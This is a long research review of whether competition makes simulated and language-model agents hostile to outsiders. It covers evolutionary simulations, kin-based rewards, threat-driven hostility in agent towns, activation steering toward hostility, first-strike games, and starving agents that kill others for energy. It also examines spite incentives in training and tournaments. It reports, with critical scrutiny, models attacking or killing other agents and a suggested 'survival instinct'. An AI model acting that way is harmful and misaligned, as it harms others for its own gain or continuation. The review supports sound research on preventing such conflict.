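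An older experiment did let agents use inherited markings to choose their victims. In *Evolution of cooperative strategies from first principles*, Turchin and Burtsev (2006) simulated agents whose neural networks could evolve to link what they sensed to elementary actions. *The Evolution of Cooperation* (2006), a Panda's Thumb blog article about the study, describes the set-up. The agents lived on a grid of 30 by 30 cells, each of which regularly received food and could hold any number of agents. At first the agents could only move towards food, eat and divide. Each inherited a visible marker of ten numbers from its parent, so agents with similar markers were usually relatives.

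When agents could not perceive the markers, three familiar strategies evolved. Hawks attacked others and took their food, doves fled, and "bourgeois" agents stayed in their own cell and attacked anyone who entered it. When agents could perceive the markers, the strategies became selective:

- **Cooperative doves** ignored outsiders and moved away from similar agents to avoid competing with them for food.
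- **Ravens** also moved away from similar agents, but attacked dissimilar ones.
- **Starlings** stayed together with similar agents and jointly attacked intruders.

Starlings, the more organised form of violence, could evolve only in cells with enough food for several agents, while ravens could evolve where there was less. This is a further reason not to treat scarcity as the only cause of conflict.

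Starlings come closer to coalitional violence than any of the learners in Oasis or Gathering. They attack jointly and distinguish insiders from outsiders by an inherited marker that no designer linked to hostility. But they defend a cell against intruders and do not raid other groups. Pack hunting did not evolve, probably because the agents had no way to travel together. The fourth test is also hard to apply to them, because an agent that cannot learn would keep attacking even after attacking stopped being useful. A better question is how many generations the behaviour would last after that.

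### An inherited choice to attack

In *Neuroevolution Arena* (Ge and Cheng, 2026), the tendency to attack is a separate inherited trait. Up to 10,000 cells live on a grid, each with its own neural network and a number that determines how it treats adjacent cells of other species. If the number is above zero, the cell cooperates; otherwise it attacks. An attacker beats a cooperator, and when two attackers meet, the one with more energy wins. When two cooperators meet, the weaker one usually joins the stronger one's species. Winners share the energy of the dead, and one of their offspring may take the empty place.

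Genetic similarity determines who can mate and who receives food from a neighbour, but a separate species label determines who can fight. Every 50 steps, the program gives a new label to any cluster of cells that is disconnected from the rest of its species. Close relatives can therefore become targets as soon as their clusters separate. The chimpanzees at Ngogo also attacked former companions after their community split, but their hostility developed over years, while the hostility in the simulation follows from a rule.

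Two other rules make the arena a poor test of coalitional violence. A cell cannot die in combat if its species has less than half as many members as its opponent's. This protects outnumbered species, but it doesn't depend on how many cells from each side meet in a fight. Cells that learn during their lives also earn a reward for winning fights, and a smaller one for facing a foreigner when at least three members of their own species are next to them. If these cells fought together, the designers' reward could explain it.

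Ge and Cheng trained populations for 50,000 generations under three sets of rules:

- **Inheritance only.** Children receive a mixture of their parents' networks with random changes, and cells learn nothing during their lives.
- **Inheritance and learning.** The first layer of the network evolves, while the later layers learn during a cell's life and pass on part of what they learned.
- **Learning throughout.** All layers learn, and children start mostly from an average of their parents' networks.

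With the smaller of two network sizes, cells that could learn lived more than twice as long during training as cells that only inherited their behaviour. Yet they did not reliably win when the researchers froze the best networks and made them compete for space. In that competition, inheritance alone did best with the smaller network and learning throughout did best with the larger one. Even this pattern is weak, because in 11 of the 15 possible pairings of conditions, one of the three sets of trained networks gave the opposite result to the other two.

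The inheritance rules thus affected which populations persisted, but the results do not show whether any of them favoured attack over cooperation. Ge and Cheng made every cell cooperative in two of the three test settings and every cell an attacker in the third. They do not report whether the tendency to attack or to cooperate became more common during training.

### Hamilton's rule for helping and harming

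Lehmann and Feldman applied Hamilton's rule to war. Under this rule, self-sacrifice can spread if relatedness times the relative's gain exceeds the helper's loss (rb > c). Relatedness is ½ for full siblings and ⅛ for first cousins. J. B. S. Haldane joked that he would lay down his life for two brothers or eight cousins, the numbers at which the two sides of the rule are equal.

Suppose an animal gives away food and so has one fewer surviving offspring, while the recipient has three more. If the recipient is a sibling, rb is ½ × 3 = 1.5, which exceeds the loss of 1, so the behaviour can spread. For a cousin, rb is ⅛ × 3 = 0.375, which is less than 1, so selection disfavours it.

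The same arithmetic applies to harm. If an attack gains the attacker one surviving offspring and takes three from the victim, the net effect on the attacker's genes is 1 − 3r. This is 1 for a stranger and about 0.6 for a cousin, but −0.5 for a sibling. Selection can therefore favour attacking everyone except close relatives, even if agents have no special hostility towards another group.

Kinship more easily explains why animals spare their relatives than why they would attack outsiders for no gain. An animal has no genetic reason to help a stranger whose relatedness to it is zero, but it also has no reason to harm that stranger at a loss to itself. Such harm can spread through the victim's loss alone only if relatedness is negative, meaning that the victim is less likely than an average member of the population to share the attacker's genes.

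### Parents that feed their young

*Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution* (Taylor-Davies, Hamon and colleagues, 2024) tested the part of the rule about helping in a population of up to 2,500 agents. As in Bejjani and colleagues' study, the researchers set no reward and the agents did not learn. Each agent could eat plants, reproduce, or give an adjacent agent a plant's worth of energy. Agents could see which others were infants and which were their own offspring. A child's network was a nearly exact copy of its parent's, so their relatedness was close to 1.

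The researchers made life harder for infants by reducing the energy they got from food, making their attempts to eat fail more often, and making their attempts to move fail more often. These changes should make being fed matter more to infants without increasing what adults lose by feeding them. Where fed infants outlived unfed ones by a larger margin, agents did more feeding and directed more of it to their own offspring. This held even after the researchers allowed for how often parents faced their young. The estimated benefit of being fed is probably too high, because an infant that survives longer for some other reason also has more chances to receive food.

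Taylor-Davies and colleagues then removed two conditions separately. In one set of runs, agents could no longer tell which infants were their own. In another, infants appeared at random places on the map instead of next to their parents. Both changes weakened the link between the benefit of feeding and how much feeding occurred, but random birthplaces weakened it more. If relatives live close together, an agent can help them just by helping its neighbours.

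These agents could not attack, so the study is evidence only about helping. Limited movement could increase or reduce violence. It makes neighbours more likely to be relatives, so indiscriminate attacks on them do more harm to the attacker's own genes. But an unfamiliar arrival is also more likely to be unrelated, and so a better target.

### Rewarding agents by genetic overlap

A designer can give learning agents something like kinship, without reproduction, by writing it into their rewards. In *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé, 2025), each agent has a string of artificial genes. It learns from its own payoff plus every other agent's payoff multiplied by h, the share of positions at which the two agents' genes match.

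Two agents with the genes 1111 and 1110 match at three of four positions, so h = ¾. If they play the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, mutual cooperation gives each agent 3 + ¾ × 3 = 5.25. The full table is:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 5.25 | 3 |
| Defect | 4 | 1.75 |

Cooperation is now better whatever the other agent does. In this game, a cooperator gives up 1 and the other agent gains 3, so Hamilton's rule predicts cooperation whenever h exceeds ⅓.

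Rosseau and colleagues trained 64 agents with different genes to play such games against each other. The agents could recognise each opponent but not see its genes, and they learned to cooperate with those whose genetic overlap with them was above the predicted threshold. This is a check that the method works rather than independent evidence for Hamilton's rule, because the rule follows from the reward the agents were given. In a second experiment, agents could not recognise opponents but played mostly within communities whose members had the same genes. They cooperated more when fewer links connected the communities.

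When agents are divided into teams, each agent treats others as either partners or rivals, whereas genetic overlap allows degrees of alliance. Rosseau and colleagues give an example in which agents of type A share 60 per cent of their genes with types B and C, but B and C share only 20 per cent with each other. If food becomes so scarce that only agents with an overlap above 50 per cent cooperate, B and C may fight while A remains allied to both.

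One version of their reward gives an agent 1 at each step while its own type survives, plus h for every other surviving type. With h = 0.6, type A earns 2.2 per step if all three types survive, 1.6 if B or C dies out, and 1 if B and C destroy each other. A therefore does best by keeping the peace. If that is impossible, it can do better by helping one type wipe out the other than by letting them destroy each other. A would then be joining a coalition against a type closely related to it.

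The example is a prediction for a later experiment, since the agents in the 2025 study could only cooperate or defect. The measure of overlap also differs from relatedness in Hamilton's rule. When each gene has two equally common variants, even two random agents match on half their genes on average, so agents have a reason to help strangers. Overlap is never negative, so under this reward an agent cannot gain from another's loss in itself, and any attack would have to bring some other benefit.

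Abrantes and colleagues had already trained agents with a related reward, in populations where agents could reproduce, die and attack. The agents first attacked everyone and later learned to recognise kin, so they became selective about whom they helped and whom they attacked. Rosseau and colleagues doubt that these results clearly show alliances that ordinary teams could not produce.

### Selecting on what a group achieves

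Evolution can also shape the rewards from which agents learn. In *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang and colleagues gave each agent an internal reward in addition to the apples it collected. A small neural network calculated this reward from how well each of the game's five players had recently done. Agents learned during the games, while selection changed these networks.

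The agents played two games. In Harvest, as in the commons game described earlier, apples grew back only near other apples. In Cleanup, apples grew only if some players left the orchard to clean a polluted water supply, which earned the cleaners nothing directly. Players could also fire at each other, and a hit took 1 point from the attacker and 50 from the target.

When each agent had its own reward network and selection depended on that agent's score, groups did no better in Cleanup than agents without internal rewards, who ended up with nothing. In Harvest, the groups did only moderately better than those agents. An agent that found cleaning rewarding helped its four partners as much as itself, so more selfish partners could outscore it. Cooperation did evolve when the program grouped the most cooperative agents together, because these agents then benefited from each other's work.

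Groups also did well without such sorting when all five players shared one reward network and selection depended on their total score. Because the players had the same internal reward, none could exploit a partner's more generous one. In Cleanup, the evolved network mostly rewarded agents for seeing others do well. Selection on the total also discourages violence within the group, since every hit lowers the total by 51 points. In Harvest, players fired less with the best version of the shared network than with individual networks.

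This experiment tested cooperation and harm within groups, but not hostility between them. The program drew five new players for each game, and no group ever met another, so a reward network could spread only by helping its players score more. If groups had been able to reach each other, a network might also have spread by leading its players to reduce a rival group's score. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (2023) lists several later methods that change agents' preferences, also to increase cooperation.

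In *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025), simulated prey and predators inherit reward functions that affect what they learn. Prey commonly evolved a negative reward for seeing predators, which resembles fear. In some runs, they instead evolved positive rewards for seeing both predators and other prey, and the reward for seeing other prey encouraged them to form groups.

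Avoiding a predator differs from attacking another group, but researchers could adapt the method to test whether spite can evolve as a preference. They could give agents visible inherited markers, a way to attack, and a reward function that can value a stranger's losses positively or negatively. If selection repeatedly produced agents that found those losses rewarding, the agents would have inherited a wish to harm outsiders, not just a habit of attacking them.

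## Conflict between groups of language-model agents

Unlike the agents in Gathering and Oasis, the language-model agents in these experiments keep the same weights while they play. If one attacks, it is responding to the situation in a way that earlier training on human text made likely, rather than learning from the competition to attack. Such experiments can show when a particular model attacks, but they are weak evidence about how competition changes a learner.

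### Models that recognise the experiment

The training text also includes published research, so a model may already know how an experiment is supposed to end. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raise this objection to a study of social conventions. Agents in that study met in random pairs and each chose a letter. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they did not. Whole populations settled on one letter. The agents might have developed this convention themselves or repeated what the literature says about such games, a kind of copying called data leakage, and the results would look the same either way.

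Barrie and Törnberg showed the rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether they recognised them. Most models identified a coordination game and correctly identified repeating the same move as the best choice after a match. Fewer correctly predicted how the game would end. Replacing the letters with unfamiliar symbols would probably not help, because the structure of the game would stay the same. It would be better to invent a game absent from the models' training data, although there would be no human results to compare with. Two other options would also be better. Researchers could control what goes into the training data, but few can do so for the models they use. They could also look for signs of recognition in a model's internal activity, but the methods for reading that activity are still unsettled.

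Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) defend their original study in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*. They argue that recognising the game doesn't reveal which letter a population will choose. The models also assumed they were playing a single partner. If every pair had stuck to its first match, as the models recommended, the population would have stayed divided. A small committed minority could also overturn an established convention, which would not happen if agents were following a script.

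This reply works well for games whose outcome depends on chance and history, but less well for conflict, where textbooks often give a single answer. Flint Ashery and colleagues mention informal tests of the ultimatum game, a well-known bargaining experiment, in which most models' outputs cited the published literature as the basis for their choices.

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) reports an audit of 576 simulation studies, in which six recent language models identified the purpose of the experiment in 65 per cent of cases. The figure was about 84 per cent for social dilemmas and other strategic games.

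Recognition can also change the result, as one of the audit's own experiments on alliances showed. Balance theory predicts that people avoid certain patterns of friendship, such as being friends with two people who are each other's enemies. When three agents saw a list of who was friends with whom, 61 per cent of their relationships ended up balanced. When they had to work out the friendships from conversation, only 34 per cent did. An agent with two friends who were enemies usually remarked on the problem but kept both friends.

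However, an agent can recognise an experiment and still respond to its payoffs. In the simulated asset markets of *Machine Spirits* (2026), OpenAI's model o3 used the word "laboratory" 311 times in 1,800 explanations of its price forecasts, while working out how to maximise its earnings. Researchers can therefore check for such a response by changing the incentives and seeing whether behaviour changes too, preferably in a way that the textbook does not predict.

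### Threats to safety and threats to values

In *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) built a virtual town of 25 agents, each with its own character, and randomly divided them into two groups. Over three simulated days, the agents made plans, moved around, talked and formed memories.

Psychologists distinguish realistic threats, which concern safety and resources, from symbolic threats, which concern values and traditions. The two usually occur together in real conflicts, so the researchers separated them by repeatedly inserting statements into what the agents perceived and remembered. In one condition, agents read that they strongly felt physically threatened by the other group but did not feel that it threatened their traditions. In other conditions, they read the reverse, that they felt both threats, or that they felt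 neither.

The table shows how each factor affected the hourly rate of hostile acts, on a logarithmic scale. A positive number means more hostility.

| Factor | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Material threat | 0.33 |
| Symbolic threat | 0.16 |
| Adjustment when both are present | −0.15 |
| Non-hostile contact with the other group in the previous hour | −0.46 |

The adjustment almost cancels the effect of symbolic threat, so threats to values increased hostility only when agents faced no material threat. Contact is a rate, while the other conditions are either present or absent, so its figure is not directly comparable with theirs.

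The researchers varied what agents believed about their safety and resources, not their actual resources, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of scarcity. The comparison condition also wasn't neutral, because its agents repeatedly read that they did not feel threatened. The model's internal activity suggests that this suppressed both kinds of threat, so part of the difference between conditions may come from reassurance.

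The experiment also provides little evidence of how agents choose victims, because the agents read which group to fear as well as seeing group labels. Labels alone had been enough to produce favouritism when Wang and colleagues asked agents to divide points. Some hostile acts were verbal. In one, an agent interrupted a discussion, attacked the other group's motives and set out a plan to dismantle that group. The researchers counted each agent's acts separately, so the results don't show whether members of a group attacked together.

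Contact between the groups arose without any instruction, and agents had about as much of it whether or not they perceived a threat. But the researchers did not control contact, so an agent that happened to have peaceful plans for the day would have had more friendly contact and committed fewer hostile acts even if contact had no effect. Köster and colleagues set the amount of contact in their experiments, which are therefore stronger evidence that contact matters, though they measured preference rather than hostility.

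The agents' bias towards their own group seems to have contributed to the hostility. Both material and symbolic threats increased this bias, which accounted for nearly all of the effect of symbolic threat on hostile acts. Material threat also had a direct effect on these acts. Agents used more hateful language under both threats, but those that used it were no more likely to commit hostile acts afterwards.

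In further runs, the researchers varied the size of the groups and where they lived. Separating the groups reduced hostile acts overall. When one group made up 80 per cent of the town, hostility came mainly from that majority, especially if the groups lived apart. For individual agents, these differences were in the same direction but were not statistically significant.

### Changing the model's internal state

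Abdurahman and colleagues also tested whether changing the model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer of its network produces as it processes text, could directly cause hostility. They described encounters with the other group and instructed the model to respond with or without hostility. They then subtracted the average activations for non-hostile responses from the average for hostile ones. The difference gave them a direction in which they could push the model's activations while it responded to new encounters.

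Pushing the model towards hostility raised the average hostility of its responses from 1.6 to 4.4 on a five-point scale, and pushing it the other way lowered the average to 1.4. Directions taken from the threat statements also made the model more hostile, though by much less.

Barrie and Törnberg recommend this kind of internal probe. It shows that the internal effects of a threat statement can make the model more hostile, but not where the link between threat and hostility came from. A model that had learned the link from novels and psychology textbooks would behave the same way. The test also doesn't explain why material threat mattered more in the town, since pushing the model towards symbolic threat increased hostility by 0.78 standard deviations, compared with 0.55 for material threat.

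All these results come from Mistral models. The researchers say they chose them because popular models such as ChatGPT and Claude suppress hostility. A town run on one of those models might have been much more peaceful under the same threats.

### When agents strike first

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, compared models directly in 320 short games. Each player is a single agent, so these are not conflicts between groups, but they show which conditions make agents start a fight. In each period, every agent chooses to attack or do nothing. Any attack ends the game, which otherwise lasts ten periods. From best to worst, the outcomes for an agent are:

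1. It attacks while the other does nothing.
2. Both do nothing.
3. Both attack.
4. It does nothing while the other attacks.

Chupilkin changed one feature of the game at a time by adding a third agent, telling the agents that the game had exactly ten periods, or letting them message each other. The upper rows of the table show the percentage of games that ended in war, out of 20 games for each model and condition. The last row shows the percentage of all agents that attacked, calculated from the number of attackers in each war.

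| | Baseline | Three agents | Known end | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Gemini | 90 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75 | 95 | 100 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet | 0 | 30 | 100 | 0 |
| All models | 65 | 81.3 | 100 | 42.5 |
| Agents that attacked | 49 | 62 | 83 | 26 |

The outcomes are ranked as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so agents can attack out of greed or fear. In the baseline game, 51 of the 52 wars began in the first period, before either agent had seen how the other behaved. GPT-5 reasoned that attacking was the only way to be sure of avoiding the worst outcome. Sonnet waited at first to see whether the other agent would cooperate.

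Part of this difference may arise because the prompt ranks the outcomes but doesn't specify whether payoffs add up across periods. If they do, a long peace can be worth far more than one successful attack. If only the final outcome counts, waiting brings no benefit.

A third agent makes peace harder because each agent then depends on two others not attacking. If each of those two independently attacks with probability 0.3, the chance that at least one attacks is 1 − 0.7² = 0.51. Some of the increase in wars therefore comes from having more agents that could attack. But a larger share of agents also attacked, 62 per cent with three agents compared with 49 per cent with two. Attacks had no particular target, so two agents attacking at once were not allies against the third. The game therefore can't show whether a third player leads to coalitions, as it did in the alliance games of Hughes and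 colleagues.

If agents know that the game ends after the tenth period, they have no future peace to protect in that period, so attacking is better whatever the other agent does. An agent that expects an attack in the tenth period gains nothing by holding back in the ninth, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. Sixty of the 80 wars began in the first period. The game had the same maximum length in every condition, so the change came from what agents knew about its length. Even Sonnet, which never attacked in the baseline game, went to war every time. However, this answer appears in game theory textbooks, and Gemini named the method, backward induction, in its reasoning. The agents may have been responding to the incentives or repeating an answer from their training data (data leakage), and the result is consistent with both.

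Chupilkin attributes the effect of messages to signalling and trust. Some agents did try to build trust, and one GPT-5 agent proposed that anyone planning to attack should announce it a turn ahead. But the number of wars in the first period fell from 51 without messaging to 33 with it, and the other agent's messages could not have caused that drop because agents could read them only from the second period onwards. Agents may have held back because they expected to communicate later, or because the mention of messages made the game seem more cooperative. After the first period, there was only one war in each condition, so the messages that agents read made no visible difference.

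### Starving agents with a way to kill

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) studies agents that can die, whereas those in Chupilkin's games risked only a bad payoff. The simulation follows Sugarscape, a classic model from the 1990s in which simple agents compete for food on a grid. Moving, waiting and sending messages all use energy, and an agent that runs out dies. Agents can share energy with a neighbour or kill it and take its energy. The prompt includes these rules but no goal.

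The harshest test placed two agents next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. Killing the other agent could extend the attacker's life but not save it. The researchers repeated the test with one extra sentence telling agents they were players in a simulation game. The table gives the percentage of trials with an attack.

| Model | Standard prompt | With the "game" sentence |
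|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83 | 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 |
| GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Sonnet 4, Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 |

Claude 3.5 Haiku faced the same rules and danger as GPT-4o but shared energy in 83 per cent of the standard trials, so scarcity alone doesn't determine whether a language-model agent attacks. The table doesn't support Masumori and Ikegami's claim that larger models are more aggressive. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, and the smaller of the two Gemini models attacked as often as the larger one under the standard prompt.

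All the percentages are multiples of a sixth, which suggests only six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five trials under one prompt and in one under the other. A difference at least that large would arise by chance about one time in 12.

Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's attacks may reflect a genuine survival instinct, since they became rarer when an added sentence said the situation was only a game. But that sentence did not change the energy rules, and a model that matches its behaviour to the kind of story it seems to be in would also act differently. *The PIMMUR Principles* cites this study as an example of a set-up so famous that models can easily recognise it. Masumori and Ikegami trace the behaviour to human text, which they think is full of reasoning about survival.

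In a larger simulation with up to 60 agents, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes attacked other agents. When food grew in two separate areas, agents gathered around each and at times moved in step with their neighbours. The researchers describe these as distinct social groups. They do not report attacks by one group on the other, so the simulation does not show a link between the groups and the violence.

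Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026), in *The Energy Society*, gave agents a less direct way to do harm. Five small models, with 4 to 9 billion parameters, earned energy by answering exam questions and used some with every word they generated. An agent that ran out stopped working until another agent donated energy. In one version, an agent could use 10 units of energy to sabotage a question so that no agent could earn energy from it.

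Only one of the five models, Qwen3-8B, committed sabotage. It did so four times, and only when the instructions told agents to maximise their own energy. This restraint is expected, because sabotage used up the saboteur's own energy and gave nothing back, and the agents' goal was to have a lot of energy, not to have more than the others. Scoring each agent on its own energy minus the others' would have given agents a reason to sabotage and better tested whether competition makes these models destructive.

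The instructions had a much larger effect on generosity. Agents almost never donated when told to maximise their own energy. When told to maximise the group's total, the model that donated most did so in 29 per cent of its actions, mostly to revive the two largest models, which used energy fastest. Some donors ran out of energy as a result. As in Tonini and Galke's study of team competition, the prompt specified whose total mattered, so the agents may have donated only because they were following instructions.

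### Selfish agents that turn on each other

Agents in the simulation described in *Why Are We Moral?* also have a moral outlook that the researchers wrote into their prompts. The setting is a prehistoric society where agents gather plants, hunt together, share food, rob, fight and have children, who inherit their parent's outlook. Each run starts with two agents of each of four types:

- **Universal** agents care about everyone.
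- **Reciprocal** agents care about those who show the same concern for others.
- **Kin-focused** agents care only about their family.
- **Selfish** agents care only about themselves. They have children but don't look after them.

The table shows in how many runs each type still had living members after 80 steps.

| Condition | Runs | Universal | Reciprocal | Kin-focused | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
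| Baseline | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| Scarce food | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Less time to negotiate | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Types hidden | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

When food was scarce, agents occasionally killed each other. Selfish agents attacked other selfish agents, reasoning that such agents would never help or share and were therefore dangerous rivals. Kin-focused agents also attacked selfish ones before they could become a threat. Reciprocal agents did best because they shared food within a coalition and kept free riders out.

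The attackers chose victims by type, but not out of loyalty to their own. A selfish agent that attacks its own type does the opposite of what a parochial altruist would do. It uses the label to predict how the other agent will behave, as the agents in the boat race used colour to judge partners, except that here the label was accurate. The coalition won mainly by cooperating and excluding others, and the paper does not describe it as attacking anyone.

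The paper argues that these killings help explain why selfish agents fail, but the survival counts give this little support. Selfish agents survived in a quarter of runs both when food was plentiful and when it was scarce. The kin-focused agents were the ones that did worse under scarcity, surviving in none of four runs, compared with six of eight when food was plentiful. Most conditions had only four runs, so even these differences are uncertain.

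The researchers acknowledge that the agents' individual behaviour largely reflects their instructions. No prompt specified which type would win, so instructions are a less likely explanation for that result, but it matches well-known theories of reciprocity that were probably in the model's training data. The researchers mainly used GPT-5 mini. When they repeated the baseline with Qwen-3.5 and Kimi-K2.5, kin-focused agents again usually won. They did not repeat the runs with scarce food, so the evidence about killing comes from one model.

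### "Tribes" without attacks

The two studies of agents competing for limited capacity are a harder case because their wording suggests group conflict, but the agents can't attack. In Mori and Johnson's game, an agent scores a point if it requests a unit when the system has enough capacity or holds back when the system is overloaded. Otherwise it loses a point.

The researchers identified the three tribes afterwards by sorting 154 agents according to how they behaved. The agents came from 43 separate runs with three or four in each, so most members of a tribe never met. Agents could not communicate and did not know who the others were. The tribes' names are also misleading, since "aggressive" agents requested a unit less often than "opportunistic" ones, in 59 per cent of rounds compared with 85 per cent.

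If four agents share a system with room for two, and each makes a request at random half the time, they overload it in an average of 5 out of 16 rounds, or 31 per cent. The smaller language models overloaded it in 54 per cent of rounds and the larger ones in 73 per cent. Mori and Johnson think more capable models may find the same patterns in past demand and so act alike. But the runs also differed in other ways, including the personalities the researchers assigned.

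Those personalities also had a large effect. With three agents and room for one, a group of cautious agents overloaded the system in 25 per cent of rounds, and a group of optimists did so in 89 per cent. All of these runs used the larger models, so model size can't explain the difference.

The tribes in Johnson's study are real groups within a single population, but the program creates them. Each of seven agents used a small language model to predict demand and had a trait that determined how far it followed or opposed the prediction. Separate code tracked each agent's loyalty to its tribe and moved disloyal agents to a tribe with similar traits. The agents usually ended up in two opposing tribes of three, with one agent on its own. Johnson notes that agents might not form such groups without this code.

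The effect of tribes on overload depended on capacity. In a population of 15, adding tribes reduced overload by 11.9 percentage points when there was room for six agents but increased it by 8.9 points when there was room for ten. The effect reversed when capacity was about half the population.

Johnson explains this by how many agents act together. One measure of how widely demand can swing is the sum of the squared group sizes. It is 7² = 49 if all seven agents move as one herd, and 3² + 3² + 1² = 19 if they move as two groups of three and a single agent. Smaller swings cause fewer overloads when capacity is scarce. When capacity is plentiful, agents without tribes spread their requests more evenly, and acting in groups makes the swings larger than necessary.

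Johnson also compares the tribes to *Lord of the Flies*, William Golding's novel about stranded boys who turn on each other, because some tribe members did well while the system failed. When the system had room for only one agent, agents that followed their model's prediction won 84 per cent of rounds, although the system was overloaded in about 92 per cent. An agent can win during an overload only by holding back, so most of these wins did not involve taking the resource from another agent.

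## Does competition train a lasting wish to harm outsiders?

Agents that fight over food or side with their own colour need not wish anyone harm. The idea that competitive training could make agents hostile to outsiders in general, which Hammond and colleagues raise, depends on five premises:

1. Some forms of competition reward agents for harming rivals.
2. Training finds the harmful behaviour.
3. Agents learn it as a disposition and not as a tactic for one game.
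4. The disposition attaches to group membership.
5. It survives later training.

Each premise can be true while the next is false. If just the first two are true, agents attack only as long as it benefits them.

### Four ways training could produce spite

The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, has examined how a wish to do harm might arise. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) call an agent spiteful if, at least under some conditions, it wants to frustrate other agents' preferences as an end in itself. The agent may direct its spite at everyone, at those who have wronged it, or at members of a particular group.

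Spite can be useful as a commitment. In the version of Chicken that Rachum and colleagues used, two agents that both press on lose 10 each. If only one presses on, it gains 5 and the other loses 2. Suppose an agent adds s to its own payoff for every point its opponent loses, and subtracts s for every point the opponent gains. Against an opponent that presses on, it values its options as follows:

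- Yield: −2 − 5s
- Press on: −10 + 10s

Pressing on is better if s is above 8/15, or about 0.53. The agent would also press on against an opponent that yields. An opponent that knows this does best to yield, so the spiteful agent keeps collecting 5, and training that rewards payoffs would favour it. But this works only if opponents can detect the spite, and two such agents lose 10 each whenever they meet.

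Competitive environments can train a wish to harm others more directly. If only the top-scoring agent survives selection, an agent can improve its chances by lowering the others' scores, so one that wants to harm them will tend to do what training rewards.

Agents could also learn spite from human preferences, without competing against each other. People in economic games take revenge on partners they will never meet again, and a model that imitates them may learn to value revenge for its own sake.

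The last route is faulty generalisation. Suppose agents keep the peace by threatening to punish any defection forever. If the threat works, nobody defects during training, so the agents never carry out the punishment and training never corrects its harshness. The problem appears only later, when another agent defects by mistake.

To reduce these risks, Macé and colleagues suggest rewarding agents for benefiting others and selecting them by their own results rather than their rank. Developers could also replace zero-sum games with tasks that train the same skills, filter vengeful behaviour out of human data, and search for situations that provoke spite so that they can penalise it.

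Macé and colleagues have several doubts about these remedies. Agents may need to punish others to deter exploitation, and it is hard to tell useful punishment from spite. Rivals might also offer worse terms to an agent they consider less spiteful, though Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small because rivals may not know how developers trained the agent. The researchers are also unsure whether developers who failed to give a system the intended goals could still make it less spiteful.

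### Scoring agents against each other

As the apple-picking example showed, relative scoring can reward an attack that leaves the attacker with less. How much harm an attack must do to be rewarded depends on whose results the developer compares. The following calculation illustrates this but is not an experimental result.

Suppose there are n agents, and each agent's score is its own result minus the mean result of the other n − 1. One agent pays c to inflict a loss of h on another. Its own result falls by c, and the mean of the others falls by h/(n − 1), so its score changes by

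h/(n − 1) − c

The attack raises the score when h is greater than (n − 1)c. The more agents there are, the more harm an attack must do to be worthwhile.

Now suppose the agents form two groups of m members each, and every agent's score is the mean of its own group minus the mean of the other. An attack on an outsider lowers the attacker's group mean by c/m and the other group's mean by h/m. The score changes by

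(h − c)/m

This is positive whenever h is greater than c, regardless of group size. An attack on a member of the attacker's own group lowers the score by (h + c)/m.

The table applies this to ten agents, split into two groups of five when groups matter. The attack takes 1 point from the attacker and 3 from the victim.

| What the agent's score measures | Attack on an outsider | Attack on an insider | Attack pays if the victim loses |
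|---|---|---|---|
| Own result | −1 | −1 | Never |
| Own result minus mean of the other nine | −0.67 | −0.67 | More than 9 |
| Own group's mean minus the other group's | +0.4 | −0.8 | More than 1, outsiders only |

Group scoring thus makes attacks worthwhile even when they do far less damage, and it also determines whom to attack. This fits Macé and colleagues' suggestion that hostility to outsiders could arise in training with a group structure if resources are scarce or developers select groups by relative success. In large groups, however, each attack changes the score very little. With 50 members on each side, the gain in the example falls from 0.4 to 0.04, which a learner could easily miss among everything else that affects its score.

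Much competitive training does not score agents relative to their rivals. The name of one common method for language models, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), is misleading in this respect. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) adapts GRPO to games between agents. Its formula subtracts the mean of an agent's own results in other runs of the same game from its result in the current run. Making a rival worse off therefore doesn't in itself improve the agent's score.

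Zero-sum self-play rewards one side for the other's losses, and developers continue to extend it. *GameSmith* (2026), for instance, scales it up with synthesised games. But the loss may be only a lost board game, and learning to win such games does not necessarily lead to attacking anyone outside them.

### Tournaments that do not reward spite

Researchers often compare strategies by having each play all the others and ranking them by total payoff. In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld explains how this can encourage spite. For example, a player might be able to secretly lower an opponent's score by 100 points without changing its own. A player that cares only about its own points has no reason to do this, but one that cares about its rank does, because the opponent may fall below it. A player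 that cares about rank would even give up a few of its own points to do it.

The incentive to harm an opponent is strongest with two entrants, because their interests are completely opposed. In a large field, a randomly chosen opponent is unlikely to be a close rival. But even there, if only two entrants have a realistic chance of winning and can recognise each other, each has a strong reason to harm the other.

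Oesterheld's solution is to divide the entrants at random into two pools. Each entrant plays only against entrants from the other pool, but the organiser ranks it only against entrants in its own. An entrant therefore never plays against its rivals for rank, so it cannot improve its own rank by lowering an opponent's payoff.

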